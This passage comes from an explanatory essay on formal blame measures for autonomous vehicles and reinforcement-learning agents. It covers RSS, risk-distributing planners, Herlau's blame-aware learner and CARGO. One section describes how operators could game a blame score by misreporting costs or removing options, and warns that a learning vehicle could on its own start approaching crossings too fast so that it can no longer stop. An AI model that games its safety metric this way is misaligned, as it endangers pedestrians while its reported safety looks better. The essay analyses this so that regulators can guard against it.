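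Even if luck doesn't affect what an agent deserves, outcomes matter in practice because they are evidence of how much risk the agent was taking. Suppose a regulator thinks a vehicle's risk of causing an injury at each crossing is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.02. If the vehicle injures somebody at the next crossing, the probability that it has the higher risk rises from 0.5 to 0.02/0.022, or about 0.91. Engineers with full access to the vehicle's logs need this evidence less, but an injury can still reveal a hazard that their estimates left out.

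## From a measure of blame to a rule for choosing actions

A vehicle can calculate its degree of blameworthiness for every option before it acts, so engineers could use this score to choose actions as well as to judge them. The vehicle could pick the action with the lowest score, rule out every action above a fixed cap, or subtract the weighted score from each action's reward. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition doesn't include a rule for choosing.

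### Minimising blame

Minimising blame makes cost irrelevant, even though the definition was meant to take cost into account. An action with the lowest probability of the harm always scores 0, however much it costs. Any action with a higher probability has a δ above 0 when compared with that one. The mitigation factor for the comparison is also above 0, because N exceeds every cost, so the action with the higher probability gets a positive score.

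The actions that minimise blame are therefore exactly those with the lowest probability of harm. Cost can only be used to break ties between them.

At the blind crossing, a vehicle that minimises blame always stops, whether N is 12 or 1,000. If it can also turn back, it does so at a cost of 100 to remove the remaining risk of 0.0005. Under the same rule, Bob would have to die for Tom, because his degree of blame is 0 if he does and about 0.01 if he doesn't. The safest choice for a vehicle may be never to leave the depot. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) call this difficulty the freezing robot problem and conclude that driving requires accepting some risk of collision.

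The proof requires N to be larger than every cost. If we drop that condition and treat N as a cut-off, as an earlier section suggested, a costly alternative can stop adding to blame. Stopping would cost 8 more than slowing, so with N = 5 slowing scores 0. Keeping speed scores 0.008 × 3/5 = 0.0048. A vehicle that picks the least costly action with a score of 0 would therefore slow.

When the measure uses expected harm and lets N depend on the stakes, the lowest-cost action with a score of 0 always has the lowest total of expected loss and cost, which is what the Hand formula recommends. But a vehicle could find that action by comparing these totals directly, without calculating blame.

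### A cap on blame

Suppose the vehicle must keep its degree of blame at or below 0.001 and takes the cheapest action that does so.

| Action | Cost | Degree, N = 12 | Within the cap? | Degree, N = 1000 | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 0.0067 | No | 0.0094 | No |
| Slow | 2 | 0.0005 | Yes | 0.0015 | No |
| Stop | 10 | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |

The vehicle slows if N is 12 and stops if N is 1,000, with the switch at N = 24. A regulator that set a cap of 0.001 but let each manufacturer choose N would therefore largely leave manufacturers to decide whether the vehicle slows or stops.

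A cap on blame always allows the vehicle at least one action, because the safest action scores 0. A cap on the probability of injury might rule out every action. A cap of 0.0004, for example, would rule out all three. But scoring the safest action 0 also makes a cap on blame lenient in bad situations. If a vehicle is sliding down an icy hill and its safest option has a 0.3 probability of injuring somebody, any cap on blame would allow that option. Someone would have to score the earlier decision to take the hill separately.

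The cap can also forbid a precaution while permitting the more dangerous action. At the second crossing described earlier, where slowing hardly reduced the risk, keeping speed scored 0.0017 and slowing scored 0.0047. A cap of 0.003 allows the vehicle to keep its speed or stop, but not to slow. The vehicle keeps its speed because doing so has no cost.

Engineers already use caps that don't involve blame. One example is a shield, a layer of software that restricts an agent to actions that meet a safety condition. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, put deterministic and probabilistic shields into simulated vehicles to prevent collisions, including in a parking lot. A probabilistic shield doesn't need N, so it avoids the problem at the second crossing.

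### A penalty for blame

With a penalty, the vehicle chooses the action with the highest value of

reward − λ × degree of blameworthiness,

where λ is the weight on blame. Let the reward be minus the cost of the action. The table gives the weights at which the vehicle would choose each action, and compares them with a penalty on the plain probability of injury.

| What the penalty applies to | Keep speed | Slow | Stop |
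|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, N = 12 | Below 324 | 324 to 16,000 | Above 16,000 |
| Blame, N = 1000 | Below 253 | 253 to 5,376 | Above 5,376 |
| Probability of injury | Below 250 | 250 to 5,333 | Above 5,333 |

When N is very large, the degree of blame almost equals the action's probability of injury minus the lowest probability available. Subtracting the same number from every action's penalty doesn't change which action is best, so the last two rows nearly agree. Only the mitigation factor, and not the comparison with a safer alternative, affects which action a vehicle that uses a penalty chooses.

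The mitigation factor makes a difference because it counts cost a second time. The reward already includes the cost of stopping, and the factor then reduces the blame for not stopping because stopping is costly. If there are only two actions and the safer one costs Δc more, the vehicle takes the safer one when

λ × δ > Δc × N/(N − Δc).

A penalty on the plain probability would require only λ × δ > Δc. With N = 12, the second count multiplies an extra cost of 2 by 1.2 and an extra cost of 8 by 3. This is why the weight at which the vehicle stops is three times as high, at 16,000 instead of 5,333. (For slowing, two actions alone would give a weight of 300. The figure is 324 because slowing carries some blame of its own.)

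Once the reward includes the costs that may justify a vehicle's action, it accounts for them in full, and there is no reason to count them again. A person who wants to avoid both burdens and blame might count a burden twice, once for the burden itself and once for the allowance other people make for someone who declined to bear it. But a vehicle has no excuses of its own, as an earlier section argued, only costs to other people that may justify what it does. If λ is 10,000, double counting makes the vehicle slow rather than stop, even though stopping would avoid an expected loss of 15 at an extra cost of 8.

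The passenger's delay may deserve more weight than the same loss to a stranger. If so, the makers could multiply it by a number they choose and publish. The multiplier N/(N − Δc) is a poor substitute because it depends on N and grows with the cost.

Taking cost out of the reward doesn't solve the problem either. If the reward is then the same for every action, any positive λ makes the vehicle minimise blame, and the proof above applies. Cost can affect the choice only if it appears outside the measure of blame, and then the mitigation factor counts it again.

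### How to lower the score without driving more safely

If a company's vehicles must stay within a cap on blame, or its engineers lose reward for blame, the company has a reason to look for easy ways to reduce the score. Besides choosing an N that lowers the score, it could change the options or their costs. The table shows three ways to do this, with N fixed at 12.

| What the operator does | Degree for slowing before | Degree for slowing after |
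|---|---|---|
| Signs a contract that adds a late fee of 7 to a full stop, which would otherwise cost 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| Removes the option of stopping | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Reports that stopping costs 11.5 instead of 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

Under a cap of 0.001, the late fee discussed earlier turns slowing from a forbidden action into a permitted one, though the pedestrians face the same danger as before. A company could also raise the cost of stopping without a contract, by loading its vehicles so badly that a sudden stop breaks the cargo. A possible safeguard is to count only what stopping would cost a competently run service.

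As long as N stays the same, removing an option can never raise the score of the options that remain, because the maximum is then taken over fewer options. A vehicle that could only keep its speed would have a degree of blame of 0 at every crossing. A vehicle with working brakes can get the same score by approaching so fast that it can no longer stop in time, because stopping is then not an available action when it reaches the crossing. A vehicle that learned to reduce its score might start doing this without anyone intending it.

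Regulators could respond by comparing every vehicle with a standard list of actions, such as everything a well-designed vehicle could have done from a reasonable approach speed. They could also score the vehicle's approach, or the decision to build it without an option, as a separate action. The standard list is simpler, but somebody would have to update it as brakes and sensors improve.

False reports are harder to detect when the cost is a matter of judgement, such as a passenger's annoyance. One check is to require a company to use the same figures everywhere. If it claims that a minute's delay costs 10 units at a crossing, it should also be willing to spend up to 10 units to save a minute when it plans routes or schedules charging. A company that lets passengers wait five minutes to save 1 unit of electricity is probably exaggerating the cost of delay.

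An agent that minimises blame has no reason to inflate costs, because the rule doesn't depend on them, but it can still benefit from removing options. Under all three rules, an agent can also benefit from manipulating probabilities, as described earlier.

### Blame as a breach of driving rules

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define blame without weighing costs case by case. They work at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, which in tort law requires people to take reasonable care when an act could harm others.

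They start from the fact that no car can be sure of avoiding every accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

They wanted a model that they could prove things about because collecting evidence from test driving is so slow. They estimate that the chance of a fatal accident is one in a million per hour of human driving, and think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

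RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

- Don't run into the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- If you can prevent an accident without causing another, do so.

For the first rule, on a single-lane road where nobody reverses, the rear car has to keep a safe distance of at least

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)).

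Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a before it responds and then brakes at b or harder, and that the front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

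Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = about 40 metres.

If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must respond properly. During the response time it may accelerate at no more than a, and after that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car may not brake harder than B. If the cars collide, a car that did not respond properly is responsible.

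Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car keeps to its own limit. Before any collision, the gap must become unsafe. At the moment it does, the rear car still has just enough room for the worst case, so a proper response ends with either a safe gap or the rear car stopped. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. They extend the proof to several lanes and show that no cars would collide if every car responded properly.

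*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) independently checks part of this. It formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about systems that move continuously, and proves that RSS prevents collisions and is optimal for cars moving along a lane.

### What RSS does with cost and probability

The safe-distance formula has no term for cost, but cost affects the choice of its parameters. A higher B protects the rear car against harder braking by the car in front, but also makes it keep a longer distance. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle in front as stationary, and the safe distance in the example would rise from 40 to about 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic couldn't flow normally if cars drove this way, and they want regulation to set the values.

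The trade-off between safety and delay is therefore settled once, in public, before anyone drives. An operator can't lower its blame by signing a contract with a late fee. The disadvantage is that the rule can't respond to unusual stakes, so it makes no more allowance for a passenger who is bleeding heavily than for one going to lunch.

Responsibility under RSS is also all or nothing. In the example, a car that follows at 41 metres is blameless, but one that follows at 39 metres and does nothing about it is responsible for a collision. If the front car brakes harder than B, the rear car is blameless even if it could have dropped back a few metres with no disadvantage. It would deserve some blame under the probability difference if it could have foreseen such braking.

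The fifth rule narrows this gap. When another driver fails to respond properly, RSS requires a car to take evasive action if it can avoid the collision without breaking its own duties to anyone else, assuming that the other driver carries on as before. The definition covers only manoeuvres that would prevent the collision and end the danger, so it excludes braking that would only halve the speed of the impact, even though that could save a life. Cao and Naumov's limit on sacrifice had a similar weakness, because it ignored actions that would probably help but might fail.

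At the blind crossing, RSS would need an assumption about how fast somebody might emerge from the corner. If slowing let the vehicle stop for anyone emerging no faster than that, slowing would comply with RSS and keeping speed would breach it. A cyclist who rode into the stationary vehicle would be responsible for that collision. The vehicle's 0.002 probability of injuring somebody after slowing would not affect these judgments.

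*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively, and points out that what counts as aggressive depends on the society. The permission matters for a machine that would otherwise freeze. The measure of blame includes no such permission, because it gives every action except the safest a positive score.

### RSS in standards and products

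RSS influenced an industry standard but did not become one. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gains traction worldwide*, an undated post from before the standard came out, described a working group at the engineering association IEEE, chaired by Mobileye vice president Jack Weast, that was preparing "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making". The standard that IEEE (2022) published that April, IEEE 2846, is more modest and sets out a minimum list of assumptions about how other road users may reasonably behave, which developers must consider when they build a safety model. Weast called it technology neutral, according to Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, and RSS was one of several pieces of research behind it.

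IEEE's working group leaves perception and prediction errors outside the scope of the standard and says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The group published a guide to applying the standard in April 2025 and an amendment that adds scenarios and types of road user in May 2026. A status report by IEEE (2026) lists eight active voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber but not Mobileye.

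Mobileye uses RSS in its own products. In its annual report for 2025, the company says that RSS constrains the driving decisions of SuperVision, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road. It had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems by the end of 2025. RSS is also part of Chauffeur, a planned system that would let drivers look away. Mobileye Drive, which needs no driver, builds on the same technology. CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026) reports that the company plans to put about 100 robotaxis with Mobileye Drive into a large American city from 2027. These are the company's own descriptions, and the number of systems delivered doesn't show how many collisions RSS has prevented.

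### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp's planner combines a cap with a penalty, but applies both to risk instead of blame. At each step, the vehicle generates many possible paths. For each path, it calculates every road user's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do to that person. Harm is the probability of a serious injury, from 0 to 1, estimated from American crash records. It increases with the change in speed that the collision would cause. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle, the formula gives a change of 9.4 metres per second for the cyclist and 0.6 for the car. The model excludes property damage and people's age and gender.

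The cap is a maximum acceptable risk. For example, the vehicle may not overtake a group of cyclists if the risk of doing so exceeds the maximum and it could stay behind them. If every path exceeds the maximum, the vehicle ignores travel time and comfort and chooses a path based only on risk. The vehicle therefore always has a permitted action, even when the least bad path is not acceptable.

Among the permitted paths, the vehicle chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, travel time and comfort. The risk part is a weighted sum of four terms:

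- the average risk to all road users;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users;
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
- a deduction for risks to people who are themselves responsible for the danger.

To see what the second term does, suppose a vehicle can pass a cyclist closely, with a risk of 0.001 to its passenger and 0.009 to the cyclist, or swing wide, with a risk of 0.006 to the passenger and 0.005 to the cyclist. Passing closely has the lower average risk, 0.005 against 0.0055. But the difference between the two people's risks is 0.008 for passing closely and only 0.001 for swinging wide. If the two terms have equal weights and everything else is the same, the vehicle swings wide.

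The same term can lead the planner to choose a path that is worse for everyone. If one path exposes two people to risks of 0.001 and 0.005, and another exposes them to risks of 0.005 and 0.0055, the first two terms add up to 0.007 for the first path and 0.00575 for the second. The planner would therefore choose the second path, though it is more dangerous for both people. Equal treatment is a poor reason to add risk that helps nobody, even if it is a reason to move risk from one person to another.

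The deduction for responsibility reduces the protection of *other* people who break traffic rules, rather than measuring the vehicle's own blame. The planner works out everywhere a road user could physically and legally go, and treats a collision outside that area as that person's responsibility. Drivers of motor vehicles also bear a small share of responsibility because of the danger their vehicles bring. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the deduction will discourage people who know that automated cars will stop from stepping in front of them. They concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life, and that the software may be unable to tell them apart.

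The deduction is meant never to give the vehicle a reason to endanger anybody, but the formula doesn't ensure this. It divides the total risk by the number of road users and doesn't divide the deduction. With four road users, each person's risk counts for a quarter. If one of them has a responsibility of 0.5, the deduction is half of that person's risk, so considering these two terms alone, the planner gains by increasing that risk. If the deduction were also divided by four, that person's risk would still count for an eighth.

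Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights on the principles. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner left its own vehicle with risks similar to those under the selfish planner and greatly reduced the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The harm from simulated accidents was broadly consistent with this, but there were few accidents, and the harm to other road users as a whole was similar under their planner and the selfish one.

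They left the deduction for responsibility out of the test because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle. They also recommend no values for the weights or the maximum risk, which they want society to agree on. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) addresses part of that choice with a planner that can switch between minimising risk from one road user's perspective and another's. To show whether less protection for rule-breakers makes people more careful or only injures more of them, a test would need road users who can learn how the vehicle behaves.

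## Computing blame and training policies with it

The blind crossing has three actions and four groups of circumstances, so anyone can check its scores by hand. A real vehicle has to consider far more variables in a fraction of a second and usually has to learn its probabilities and costs from data. Several researchers have worked on these problems, and some have used measures like blame to train policies.

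### How much computation blame takes

To score the actions at the crossing, a program solves the causal model once for each of the 12 combinations of action and circumstances, adds up the probability of injury for each action, and compares the actions in pairs. Doubling the number of causal settings (combinations of causal model and context) roughly doubles the time this takes. Hammond and Belle cite Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's result that the time is polynomial in the size of the model, the number of causal settings and the number of actions.

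Working out whether an event was an actual cause is much harder. Under the older Halpern–Pearl definition, the program has to find a set of other variables, and values to give them, so that changing the event would have prevented the outcome. It then has to check that, with the event unchanged, the outcome still happens no matter which remaining variables it resets to their actual values. With 30 other variables, there are about a billion sets to try.

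Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved in 2002 that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under the original version of that definition, which makes it as hard as any problem of deciding whether some choice works against every response. Halpern's 2015 definition makes the problem easier, but it is still NP-complete for a single event. No polynomial-time method is known under either definition.

A vehicle that has to act quickly can therefore calculate blame from the probability difference and leave investigators, who have more time, to determine what caused a collision. Rules about *causing* harm, such as Beckers's or Braham and van Hees's, require determining causation in every possible setting before each action, which is realistic only if the model is small or has a simple structure.

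Even the probability difference becomes slow to calculate when there are many variables, because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible contexts. Twenty variables give about a million contexts, and forty give about a trillion. The vehicle could examine a random sample, but it would need a large one because injuries are rare. Estimating the 0.002 risk of injury if it slows to within about 10% takes about 50,000 samples, and estimating the 0.0005 risk if it stops takes about 200,000. Engineers can avoid this delay by using a model that is quick to query, or by doing the calculations in advance and training a policy on the results.

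### Learning probabilities and costs from data

Hammond and Belle use a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, a branching structure that stores probabilities together with logical rules about which combinations of variable values are possible. Looking up a probability is quick because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the diagram's size. Calculating blame still means adding up many combinations, but the program can skip the impossible ones, which made up nearly all the combinations in their three datasets.

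| Dataset | Records | Yes-or-no variables | Conceivable combinations | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer tests and treatment | 100,000 | 12 | 4,096 | 52 |
| Managing a team in a game | 7,446 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 4,800 |
| Trolley problems | 360 | 23 | 8,388,608 | 180 |

The program learns the diagram from records of circumstances, decisions and outcomes. To estimate what an action would do, it finds how often the outcome followed that action in each context, then averages over the contexts:

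P(φ if a) = Σ P(φ | a, x) × P(x).

Here x ranges over the contexts. The result is the effect of the action only if the context includes whatever led people to choose that action. Users can supply their own utilities or let the program infer them from the recorded decisions. To infer them, the program assumes that people choose each option in proportion to its expected utility, so an option chosen twice as often has twice the expected utility.

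Hammond and Belle generated the synthetic lung cancer records from a published model in which doctors decide whether to order a CT scan, a mediastinoscopy (a riskier surgical examination of the chest) or both. A CT scan is more likely to give a false positive, which can deprive a patient of the best treatment. For patients who needed that treatment, the program computed a degree of blameworthiness of 0.013 for using only a CT scan and 0.000 for using only a mediastinoscopy. When a patient died during testing and the doctor had not ordered a mediastinoscopy, it computed 0 for the death, because ordering one could only have made that death more likely.

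The game data come from more than 1,000 people who assigned tasks to virtual workers. The players also reported how happy they were with the result, so the data can be used to test the assumption about utility. Hammond and Belle found no clear positive relationship between how often players used a strategy and how happy it made them. The utilities the program inferred were almost identical to how often each outcome occurred, and the best rating for quality ranked only third. Hammond and Belle still find the assumption plausible and suggest that the players may have had too few rounds to learn what worked, or that their strategies hardly affected the result. Either explanation could be true, but in both cases the records of what players did are poor evidence of what they wanted.

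Hammond and Belle surveyed people about 30 trolley problems with different characters on the two tracks, such as a pet, a best friend or 100 people. Participants could do nothing, flip a switch that works with probability 0.6, push whoever was on the side track in front of the trolley, or sacrifice themselves. In one test of the program, 100 people are on the main track, and the agent can't tell whether the people on the side track are strangers or its family. When the probability that they are family rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent's degree of blame for the family's death after flipping the switch rises from 0.264 to 0.554. Its degree of blame for letting the 100 people die falls from 0.153 to 0.110, because saving them has become more costly.

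These changes go in the right direction, but the first two scores are too high. If the switch works 60% of the time, flipping it kills the family with a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. A degree of blameworthiness can't exceed the probability difference, so the published scores would require a switch that works about nine times in ten. The small dataset may explain this. With 360 answers spread over 30 scenarios, very few people can have flipped the switch towards their own family, so the program had little evidence of how often that succeeds.

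Hammond and Belle checked that blame was 0 where it should be and higher where they expected it to be. They did not compare the scores with the blame that people assign, a comparison they say might require an extensive survey. Such a comparison would also have to separate errors in the definition from errors in the learned probabilities.

### A learner that tries not to cause a fire

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trying actions and seeing which bring the most total reward. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, changes the reward to penalize the agent for a bad outcome only to the extent that the agent is to blame.

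In the example, a camper named Albert is in a dry forest. Camping at a safe site is worth 10. Camping at an unsafe site, which is easier to reach, is worth 20, but a campfire there will burn the forest down. A burnt forest is worth −100, and an arsonist will always burn it down eventually if Albert doesn't. The total is therefore −100 if Albert doesn't camp, −90 if he camps safely and −80 if he camps unsafely, so an ordinary learner chooses the unsafe site. The probability difference for the fire is 0 because the forest is certain to burn whatever Albert does.

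Herlau gives the learner a causal diagram. A is 0 for no camping, 1 for the safe site and 2 for the unsafe one, P is 1 if the arsonist starts a fire, and F is 1 if the forest burns:

F = 1 if A = 2 or P = 1; otherwise F = 0.

This kind of diagram doesn't represent time, but the learner moves through a series of steps. To connect the two, Herlau starts the factors behind A and P at 0 and fixes each one's value as soon as something in the environment changes it.

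When the forest burns, the program finds every actual cause of the fire, using the older Halpern–Pearl definition. If both fires happen, each is a cause. For each cause, the program then works out how much the agent's behaviour hastened it:

blame = 1 − T/T⁺.

T is the expected number of steps until the event, given what the agent has just done. T⁺ is the longest the agent could have expected to delay it. If the event would be 50 steps away had the agent done its best to delay it, but a reckless action brings it to 5 steps away, the blame is 1 − T/T⁺ = 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. T⁺ then falls by only one at each step, so good behaviour afterwards doesn't erase the blame while the danger remains. If the agent removes the danger and the event is now 60 steps away, T⁺ rises to 60 and the blame falls to 0. A driver who is usually reckless therefore gets no blame for an accident on a day when she drives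 safely.

Herlau uses time instead of probability because an episode ends as soon as the forest burns. If the agent burns it first, the records never include the arsonist doing so, and the agent appears able to prevent the arson by starting the fire itself. The program therefore assumes that the arsonist would have acted some time after the episode ended. But a ratio of times has the odd effect that bringing a fire forward by one step gives a blame of 0.5 if the fire was two steps away, and only 0.01 if it was 100 steps away.

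Finally, the program multiplies the penalty of 100 by the highest blame for any actual cause. The last column of the table shows the rewards with Herlau's estimates of blame applied.

| Albert's choice | Ordinary total | Highest blame for a cause | Total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camping | −100 | 0.002 (arson) | −0.2 |
| Safe site | −90 | 0.002 (arson) | 9.8 |
| Unsafe site | −80 | 0.989 (own fire) | −78.9 |

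In the experiment, the arsonist had a 0.1 chance of burning the forest at each step. Herlau trained 50 learners of each kind and tested each on 100 episodes. Measured by the ordinary rewards, the blame-aware learners averaged −90.008 and the others −80.000, so the former camped safely and the latter burnt the forest. In a harder version, the agent's actions sometimes fail. The averages were then −90.640 and −82.286, and the blame for the unsafe fire was 0.741. (The text describes the parameter for this as the chance that an action has no effect, but the results only make sense if it is the chance that the action works.)

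Herlau notes that cost influences the agent's choice but not its blame. The effort of reaching the safe site appears in the reward, and the blame for an unsafe fire is 0.989 however great that effort is. This avoids the double counting that occurs when a penalty uses cost-sensitive blame. But if the safe site were so hard to reach that camping there was worth −80 instead of 10, the agent would not camp at all. If it had to camp somewhere, it would burn the forest, because the safe option would score −80.2 and the unsafe one −78.9. Whether the forest is protected then depends on how large the penalty is compared with the effort.

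The experiment is a toy problem with two people, one decision that matters and a diagram small enough for the program to find every actual cause. Finding them all would be the hard part in a larger diagram. Herlau also assumes that someone has already drawn the diagram and specified how events in the environment set its variables. The agent learns only which variables it can influence.

### Avoidable risk in traffic

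In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) apply a related idea to a more realistic task. In a simulator, several automated cars must merge from a ramp onto a main road among cars that imitate human drivers. At each decision, an automated car can change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or keep its speed.

During training, a generative model predicts eight possible futures for each action, five steps ahead. Another model assigns each future a safety cost, based on collisions and on how soon the cars would hit each other if nothing changed. The action's *tail risk* is the average cost of the worst two futures. Counting near misses matters because a hazard with a probability of 0.01 would appear in a set of eight futures only about 8% of the time.

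Teng and colleagues define a car's responsibility as the amount by which its action's tail risk exceeds the average under a safer reference policy. They obtain the reference policy by multiplying the car's current probability of choosing each action by e^(−risk) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. They calculate the excess separately for each car that the action could affect and weight it by the estimated influence of one car on the other. They ignore negative values, so a car can't make up for endangering one driver by protecting another.

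This excess resembles the probability difference with severity included, but its baseline depends on how often the car already chooses each action. Suppose three actions have tail risks of 3, 1 and 0.5. If the car currently chooses each equally often, the reference policy has an average risk of 0.80, so choosing the riskiest action gives a responsibility of 2.20. If the car already chooses the riskiest action 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the reference policy's average risk is 2.62, and the responsibility for the same action is 0.38. The measure therefore assigns less responsibility for each high-risk action to a car that chooses such actions often. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula avoids this because it compares the action with every alternative, however rarely the agent chooses it.

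Responsibility in CARGO does not reduce the reward. It sets a minimum for how much the next update of the policy must reduce the car's risk. With χ for the car's average responsibility over an episode, the target is

2 × χ/(χ + 1),

but never more than half of what Teng and colleagues estimate a single update could achieve. In the example, the target would be about 1.4 for the car without a habit and 0.6 for the reckless one. The targets apply only when an update that improves the reward would break the limits on safety cost. The program then looks for a similar policy that meets both the limits and the targets, and lowers the targets in stages if it can't find one. If even the limits are out of reach, it keeps the old policy.

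Teng and colleagues compared CARGO with seven other methods, using 300 test episodes at each traffic density. In dense traffic, every car on the ramp merged without a collision in 31.0% of episodes with CARGO, compared with 18.7% for the best other method, and 4.7% of episodes had a crash, compared with 10.7%. In light traffic the crash rates were 2.0% and 2.3%, a difference of one episode. Even with CARGO, the cars are far from driving well in dense traffic, where about 64% of episodes ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge.

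To test what the responsibility measure contributes, Teng and colleagues also trained a version that gives every car the same responsibility but is otherwise identical.

| Traffic | Crashes: CARGO | Crashes: equal shares | Success: CARGO | Success: equal shares | Speed in m/s: CARGO | Speed in m/s: equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.0% | 7.0% | 88.0% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 16.2 |
| Medium | 2.7% | 5.3% | 50.7% | 49.7% | 22.8 | 16.7 |
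| Dense | 4.7% | 6.7% | 31.0% | 13.0% | 22.0 | 13.9 |

The clearest difference is in speed. With equal shares, cars that had caused little risk also had to become more cautious, and traffic slowed by about a third. The reduction in crashes is less certain in dense traffic, where results varied so much between test runs that the two ranges overlapped.

This measure of responsibility also leaves out the cost of avoiding harm. Delay counts only in the reward, which favours speed and early merging. Once trained, the cars drive without the models that predict risk or assign responsibility, so the slow calculations don't delay them on the road. But this also means a car can't recalculate anyone's responsibility when it meets a situation unlike those in its training.

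### Learning moral reasons from a judge

Some researchers leave expected outcomes out of moral decisions. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) trains a simulated robot to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may fall into the water and drown, and the robot may push somebody off the bridge by bumping into them.

The robot learns rules from a "moral judge", in this case a program that corrects it when it fails in a duty. It learns that somebody in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, that somebody on the bridge is a reason not to push them, and that rescue comes first when these duties conflict. Separate neural networks learn how to deliver the package, how to rescue people and which moves risk pushing somebody. A shield blocks the risky moves unless a rescue requires them.

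Somebody fell in during 631 of 1,000 test episodes, and the robot carried out a rescue in each of those. It pushed somebody 44 times, the same number of times its duties conflicted. Dargasz compared it with an agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. Somebody fell in during 874 of that agent's 1,000 episodes, and it carried out a rescue every time without pushing anybody. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still have time for the rescue. It had also learned where people fell in, and waited there.

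The rule-following robot can't adjust to probabilities this way. In another test, every episode started with one person in the water and another on the bridge, and bumping into somebody pushed them off half the time.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Rescues in 1,000 episodes | People pushed off the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.3 | 413 | 450 |

Suppose that waiting one step would let the person on the bridge move away. At a drowning rate of 0.1, waiting would reduce the chance of a rescue from 0.761 to about 0.685. If we ignore costs, the robot's degree of blameworthiness would be about 0.08 for a drowning if it waited and 0.46 for pushing somebody if it rushed. At a drowning rate of 0.3, the figures would be about 0.12 and 0.45. The robot always rushes, even though waiting looks better at both rates.

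Dargasz defends the rule by arguing that the judge was not supposed to know the probabilities. The rule also prevents sudden changes in behaviour for trivial reasons. By contrast, an agent that maximises a weighted reward might switch from waiting to rushing when the chance of drowning rises from 0.10 to 0.11, and its designers might not have chosen that threshold deliberately. The same objection applies to a cap on blame. Still, a rescuer who can see that the swimmer is calm ought to take this into account, and Dargasz accepts that ignoring consequences may be a significant limitation.

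The rules also save computation. The weighted agent needs a weight large enough to put moral duties first. On a larger map with three bridges, Dargasz's calculation of this weight exceeded its two-hour limit, but the robot with rules could still train. It rescued people in 568 of the 577 episodes where somebody fell in, and it again pushed people only when its duties conflicted, which happened 40 times.

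### Claude's constitution and the formal measure

A language-model agent has no list of actions with a probability and a cost for each, but its developers can describe in words what it should consider. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists considerations for deciding whether to help with something that might do harm, and several of them correspond to terms in the formal measure.

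| Consideration in the constitution | Counterpart in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition |
|---|---|
| How likely the help is to lead to harm | Probability of the outcome under the action |
| How much the help adds to what is freely available | Probability difference |
| What people lose if Claude refuses | Action cost of refusing |
| How severe and reversible the harm is, and how many people it affects | None |
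| Whether Claude contributes directly or is a distant cause | None |
| Whether the people at risk have consented | None |

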